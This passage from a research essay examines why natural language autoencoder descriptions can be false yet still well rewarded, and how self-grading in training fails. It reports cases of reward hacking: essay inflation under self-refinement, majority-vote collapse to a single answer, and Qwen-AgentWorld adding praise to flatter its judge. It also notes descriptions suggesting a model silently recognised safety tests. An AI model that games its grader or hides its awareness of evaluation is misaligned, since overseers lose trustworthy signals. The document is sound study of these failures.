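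The second pattern helps explain why the falsehoods persist. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The name is wrong, but it points the reconstructor toward Korean history, so including it can earn a higher reward than leaving it out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes that the reward measures how close a claim is to the right subject. True claims do better because they tend to be closest.

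Denamganaï tested this by comparing pairs of descriptions to see which gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. An activation's own description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. Another model then altered a single claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave a closer reconstruction than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%.

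The rebuilt activations were already about 22 degrees from the originals, and altering one claim added an average of only 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees. If the original and rebuilt activations are scaled to length one, the altered claim raises the squared error by about half a percent and the paraphrase raises it by about 17%. The reward therefore penalizes unfamiliar wording far more than a false word in a familiar sentence.

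The 60.2% probably understates how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. When the original claim was itself made up, both claims being compared are false, and each should win about half the time.

### Starting from false descriptions

If truth has so little effect on the reward, an NLA that starts with false descriptions might keep producing them. One research group tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and a fifth of the usual training documents. For the normal warm start, Claude described each text as well as it could. For the false one, it had to write statements related to the text but untrue. For example, it said that an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

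Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts, scoring each from 0 for false to 1 for true, with partial credit. The group calls the average score the share of plausible claims.

| Warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training | FVE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
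| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The false start barely reduced reconstruction quality, but it left the descriptions about a tenth as plausible. Training also made the normal descriptions less plausible than they had been after the warm start.

The group offers two explanations. One is that a small amount of true content accounts for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the final token matters a lot for reconstruction. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that, for Gemma 3 12B, removing the last of three paragraphs, the one about the final token, hurt reconstruction far more than removing the first two. The group also trained an NLA whose warm start contained only the last paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

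The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor learns to decode. Like the cookbook, this would be a private code made of ordinary English statements. Both explanations could be true. To measure how much each contributes, one could swap the opening paragraphs of false-start descriptions between texts while leaving the last paragraph in place. If FVE hardly changed, the false claims would carry little information.

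The experiment used one small, rather old model, and the plausibility scores depend on a language model's judgment. Descriptions from larger models are more accurate. The group notes that for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details held up. Yet that NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than both small NLAs. This compares different models, but it gives no reason to treat a high FVE as a sign that descriptions are true.

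### What the reward leaves open

When many descriptions allow equally good reconstructions, the reward doesn't determine which one the verbalizer writes. Here that depended mainly on the warm start. At the optimum under a KL penalty, two descriptions with equal rewards keep the odds they had before training, so a false description that started out a hundred times as probable as a true one remains so. Joint training adds to this effect because the reconstructor is trained only on the kind of description the verbalizer already writes. A true description in an unfamiliar style may then score worse than a false one in the usual style.

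Reinforcement learning does remove text that wastes space. In another run, the same group added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description. It disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up part of a 150-token limit. An invented detail that varies with the text doesn't have this disadvantage.

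In a follow-up trial, the warm start instead taught the verbalizer to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the text. After training, it wrote passages that often resembled the original in subject or tone but got the details wrong, and its FVE was 0.67. The trial was quick, but it suggests that summaries, falsehoods and imitations can all earn about the same reward.

### Adding a reward for facts

If true and false descriptions earn nearly the same reward, a small extra reward for truth should be able to select the true ones without lowering FVE much. One researcher has tried this on Qwen 3.6-27B. A language-model judge found no support in the text for about 90% of the specific claims in that NLA's descriptions, such as names and numbers. These details still mattered for reconstruction, since replacing them with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while changing the general content and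 keeping the details lowered it by 0.072.

The researcher then added a reward term for the share of named details that also occur in the original text. Over 800 more training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. The false details were therefore not needed for the level of reconstruction the NLA had already reached.

This is one author's preliminary result on one model. There was no matching 800-step run without the new term, so the term may have prevented some improvement in FVE. The check looks only for exact matches, so it would reject "twelve" where the text has "12", and it would accept "Jake fired Mary" even if Mary fired Jake in the text. A verbalizer could also raise the score by naming fewer, safer things.

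Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem with a more flexible check. They had Claude Opus 4.8 score the accuracy of each description and added the score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. One text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy gave only a "likely university setting". The descriptions became vague even though Claude's instructions were to give almost no credit for statements that were true but empty.

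Applying the same reward only for the last 50 of 550 iterations worked better. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions' vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear loss was that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activation.

### Claims about the model's reasoning

All of these checks compare a description with a text, but no text can settle claims about what the model is planning or what it believes, which matter most to an auditor. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the claim about the model's decision could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

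Intervening in the model can test some of these claims. For the carrot couplet, the description of the activation at the end of the first line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended. This is much stronger evidence for a plan than a high FVE could be, because the reconstruction reward played no part in the test.

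Other claims are harder to verify. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized many safety tests as tests without mentioning it. The descriptions suggested this less often when researchers made the tests more realistic, and more often when researchers pushed the model's activations toward awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows these changes, but object that it might represent only how artificial a prompt looks, rather than a belief about being tested. Such a state would respond to the changes in the same way.

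Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal the cause of a wrong answer when that cause is known. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then removed the hint to see whether it had caused the wrong answer. A judge tried to identify the cause from a description of the activation at the hint. The judge's accuracy improved only during the first 100 iterations of training, and neither the accuracy reward nor the other changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, no reward for reconstructing the activation could teach the verbalizer to report the cause.

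## What changes when a model grades its own outputs?

Developers often have a single model both produce outputs and grade them, which saves them from running a second model or collecting labels. The grades are less useful if the model makes the same mistakes when grading as it does when producing. This problem can also arise in an NLA, whose verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of one language model. The reconstructor reads the verbalizer's descriptions and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

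### Shared errors, familiarity and adaptation

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a grader passes every correct answer. An independent grader that misses 30% of the wrong answers leaves 6% of all answers wrong and undetected. A grader that shares the model's misconceptions might miss 90%, leaving 18%. If the developer discards every rejected answer, 93% of the rest are correct with the independent grader (80 of 86), but only 82% with the other grader (80 of 98), compared with 80% without grading. Adding a second independent grader with the same miss rate, whose misses were unrelated to the first one's, would cut the undetected errors to 1.8% of all answers. Repeating the check with the grader that shares the model's misconceptions would change little, because it would mostly miss the same errors.

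A model that grades its own outputs can miss an error because the false belief that produced the error also makes it look right. A model with the false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it. If the model has the correct belief, Canberra, and wrote "Sydney" by a slip, it has a good chance of catching the mistake.

Familiarity is a preference for text the model would have written itself, whether or not the text is true. It probably includes the likelihood bias of judges and a preference for certain formats and kinds of evidence.

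Adaptation happens when training moves the producer toward whatever the grader overrates. Suppose the grader gives correct answers 8 points out of 10, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets 10. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimum multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(2/β). With β at 0.25, that is a factor of about 3,000, and the wrong answer's share grows from 0.1% to 75%. This can happen with an independent grader too, but if one model fills both roles, the producer may already tend to produce what the grader overrates, so training has less far to go.

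### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Having different judges rank the same answer can separate the two explanations. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions from practicing physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The measure of bias is the average rank an answer got from the other seven models minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it.

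On this measure, all eight models ranked their own answers too high, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows four of the models, with two other measures.

| Judge | Places gained from own judge | Own judge's score minus outside judges' (0–5 scale) | Competitors ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
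| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

The last column reflects quality as well as bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put itself first, but the outside judges also placed it about second on average. Its gain of 0.97 is close to the largest possible, so we can't tell from the figures whether it is less biased than the GPT models. Scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the outside judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, which can happen if it scores all answers harshly. Such harshness may help explain why *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrate their own answers, with biases from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

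Neither hiding the authors' names nor removing the grading criteria eliminates the bias, so the judges evidently respond to something in the text itself. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. When Ansari and colleagues removed the list of grading criteria on 100 questions, the average was 1.26.

A model from the same family is hardly more independent. The two judges in each family together ranked the family's answers 1.27 places higher than other families' judges did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each answer's own author. If it is a plain average, the two results together imply that, compared with judges from other families, models ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher and their sibling's answers about 1.2 places higher. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found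 a similar pattern among models that work with images, where nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models showed a preference within the family.

These comparisons show that judges disagree, but not which judge is right. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results, and a model may sometimes be right to score its own answer higher than other judges do. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments. Finding errors that every judge shares also requires such a standard. If all eight models approved the same outdated dosage advice, the measured bias would be zero.

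When a model grades its own outputs in best-of-N selection, it has generated every candidate, so any general preference for its own text cancels out. It still favors its most typical answers and fails to detect some of its errors.

### Repeated self-refinement

A model can adapt without changes to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers started with 23 essays written by people and hired 23 annotators with backgrounds in the humanities. Three annotators scored each version by the same criteria.

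When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, its scores for the essays started close to the human ratings but rose well above them. Human ratings fell in the last round, while the judge's scores stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but human raters thought the essays were improving in later versions.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a fresh session, without the earlier drafts and feedback. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so using the same model as author and judge was not enough to cause the problem. They then varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see. A gap between the judge's scores and the human ones appeared when both saw one round or both saw three, and it was larger with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant.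 Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

A fresh session is therefore an easy precaution, though with only 23 essays per condition, a real gap could fail to reach statistical significance. The experiment always used the same model as author and judge, so it can't show how much of the inflation came from sharing a model. The fresh judge also had no influence on the rewriting, so its scores don't show how reliable it would be if the author were trying to raise them.

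### Training on a model's own votes

In a simple form of self-grading for mathematics problems, the majority vote among a model's answers becomes the label, and every response that agrees with it earns a reward of 1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 responses per question (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). With three sets of training problems, accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. For two of those sets, peak accuracy matched that of training on the true answers.

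With DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This gets a perfect score because 32 identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar run, in which a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel.

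*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with four based on the model's confidence. All five produced early gains and then a decline, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The decline was slower with majority voting and a measure called self-certainty. Tuning the settings postponed the collapse, but even the most stable run with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

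Developers can also stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that a labeled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, was enough to identify a good stopping point. Without labels, rising agreement among samples is a poor guide to when to stop. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement also rises, though more slowly, when a model is trained on true answers.

Another remedy is to use the model's answers to a rephrased question as labels for the original. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports stable training with such cross-checks on two datasets where three self-rewarding methods collapsed. But a model that answered 0 to both wordings would still receive the full reward, so the cross-checks make collapse harder to reach but don't remove the incentive for it.

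Freezing the labels does remove it. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every question before training and used those answers as labels throughout. A model that answers 0 to everything then scores badly, because the labels no longer change with its answers. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the peak with labels voted on during training. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the labels, and the model can't correct them as it improves.

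### Sharpening what the model already covers

He and colleagues explain the pattern with the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35%, and other answers the remaining 25%. The wrong answer wins the vote. With a reward of 1 for agreement and β at 1, training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by e, about 2.7, which raises its share to 64%. Two more rounds, each starting from the newly trained model, raise it to 83% and then 93%, while the correct answer falls to 4%. If the correct answer had been the one that started at 40%, its share would have grown in the same way.

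The theorem assumes that the winning answer never changes and that each update makes it more probable. Under these assumptions, the model converges on the answer that was winning at the start, whether or not it is correct. In one test, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first answer.

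Huang and colleagues (2025) give a broader version of this account. According to the summary in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), self-reward can only "sharpen" knowledge that the model already covers. If the correct answer appears in one sample out of 50, sharpening might make it the usual answer, but it can't strengthen an answer the model never produces.

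Training on many problems at once can do more than the single-question theorem suggests, because all the problems share one set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the changes that majority-vote labels and true labels would make to five models' weights. Less than 1% of the influence on how a model's answer to a question changed came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. Averaged over enough questions, the two kinds of label pushed the weights in almost exactly the same direction.

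Wrong labels do little harm in this setting if the errors are unrelated, because their effects cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the one from the true labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a fixed rule, which picked the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

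This explains how a model can correct answers it usually gets wrong. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on its own votes on other problems, the model got 13 of those 66 right, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model could presumably already produce the correct answers sometimes, so the result fits the broader account of sharpening.

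Most of the gain was still sharpening, meaning the model learned to give in a single response the answer it already gave most often. On all of MATH-500, training on voting labels raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 from true labels. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from true labels.

### When is judging easier than producing?

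Self-grading can add information if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number may take a long search, but multiplying them takes seconds. A model that checks its factors this way isn't relying on the judgment that produced them, so it won't necessarily fail to catch the errors it made. In the opening example, using the same model for both steps would matter much less if the check worked this way.

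He and colleagues are hopeful about tasks where an answer is easier to check than to produce. An error in a proposed integral can be hard to see, but a program can test the integral numerically at a few points. They report that training with this kind of verification kept improving without the collapse they saw with rewards based on confidence or voting. The gain depends on the check being separate from the model's original reasoning. If the model only rereads its argument and judges whether it sounds convincing, the misconception that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it. For an essay or a medical recommendation, there may be no easier check to run.

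### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

When a grader reads the output directly, praise within that output can also raise its score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes a language model trained to simulate software environments, for instance by predicting what a terminal would print after a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as factuality and consistency. The model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, neither of which made the simulation more accurate.

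The team responded by adding a rule-based check. For some of the data, a program tested the prediction and returned 0 or 1, regardless of any praise. The team rescaled this result to match the judge's range, which ends at 25, and combined the judge's score with it at a ratio of 9 to 1. If those are weights, failing the check lowers the total by 2.5 points, while persuading the judge to add one point on every criterion raises it by 4.5, so the check alone would leave flattery worthwhile. But the team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so praise did not raise the score in those cases. It also removed the model's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction.

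A crude check can increase reward exploitation. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. When they added a keyword check for visual evidence, the share of outputs that exploited the reward rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. A model can mention the right objects without using the image. Checking the evidence with a language model did reduce exploitation, but on a different task, reading charts.

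### Does working backward escape these problems?

Wang and colleagues, who developed FLIP, defend working backward by arguing that models are often better at generating text than at judging it. They cite a finding that even GPT-4's verdicts matched its own answers only 76% of the time, and that smaller models did worse. Their training experiment doesn't test self-grading, though, because an OLMo model produced the outputs and the reverse models were Qwen models.

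Reversal removes some weaknesses of self-grading. The reverse model doesn't give a verdict that praise in the output could raise. Reversal also stops rewarding collapse into one answer. A model that answers 0 to everything does best under a majority vote but worst under a reverse score, because its output contains no information about the question. He and colleagues class DuPO, a training method that rewards recovery of the original input, as an external reward because the input is real text that the model didn't write. But the input isn't evidence that the answer is true, and the main collapse risk is now parroting, where the model repeats the input in its output.

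Shared errors survive the change of direction. Suppose users ask three questions equally often: which city is Australia's capital, which is its largest city, and where its parliament sits. A well-informed model gives the right one of Sydney and Canberra 98% of the time. A misinformed model does the same, except that it names Sydney as the capital 90% of the time. If each model's reverse probabilities follow from its forward ones by Bayes' rule, they give the question about the capital these probabilities:

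| Reverse model | Shown "Sydney" | Shown "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 2% | 49% |
| Misinformed | 47% | 9% |

The misinformed model gives its own mistake the higher score, because the score depends on which question would have led that same model to answer "Sydney". If the well-informed model answers "Sydney" by a slip, its own reverse score exposes the error. Self-reversal can therefore catch slips and misread questions, but it tends to approve settled false beliefs. Familiarity may also bias the scores again, because a model may recover questions more easily from answers that follow its own habits.

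How adaptation plays out depends on where the reverse model comes from.

| Reverse model | Shares the producer's false beliefs | Changes during training | Main danger in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the producer | Nearly all at the start | No | Settled errors and fixed weak spots |
| Separately trained, then frozen | Those common to both models' data | No | Fixed weak spots, unfamiliar outputs |
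| Jointly trained | Depends on its starting point | Yes | A private code |

A frozen copy of the reverse model is less safe than frozen labels because it has to score anything the producer writes, which leaves room for failures like DialoGPT's parroting. Frozen labels give the producer only one answer per question to match or miss. Freezing can also make a grader less useful as the producer changes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as live votes but produced far less of the update that true labels would have given.

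Joint training lets the reverse model keep up, at the risk of a private code. Using one set of weights for both directions amounts to joint training even if nobody intends it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues analyze a related reward, the log probability a model gives to a reference answer after its own reasoning. The same derivation applies to reversal. With a single set of weights θ, the gradient of the average reward is the average of

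log q(x|y) × ∇ log p(y|x) + ∇ log q(x|y)

where ∇ is the direction in which a change to θ raises a quantity fastest. The first term makes outputs with a high reverse likelihood more probable. The second makes the model better at recovering inputs from whatever outputs it now writes. Dropping the second term doesn't freeze the grader, since every update to the producer also changes the weights that do the grading.

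Using the same network for both legs of a round trip isn't always harmful. Attia and Fikri's translation model did this and still improved, perhaps because it had already learned from human translations what words mean in both languages.

A separately trained reverse model from another family, preferably one trained on human-written pairs, is the better choice when the main worry is factual errors that the producer makes consistently. Its independence is worth measuring, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. One could collect 200 of the producer's wrong answers, pair each with a correct answer to the same question, and count how often each reverse model scores the wrong one higher. If the true rate were 30%, the measured rate would usually fall within about six points of it, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 90%.
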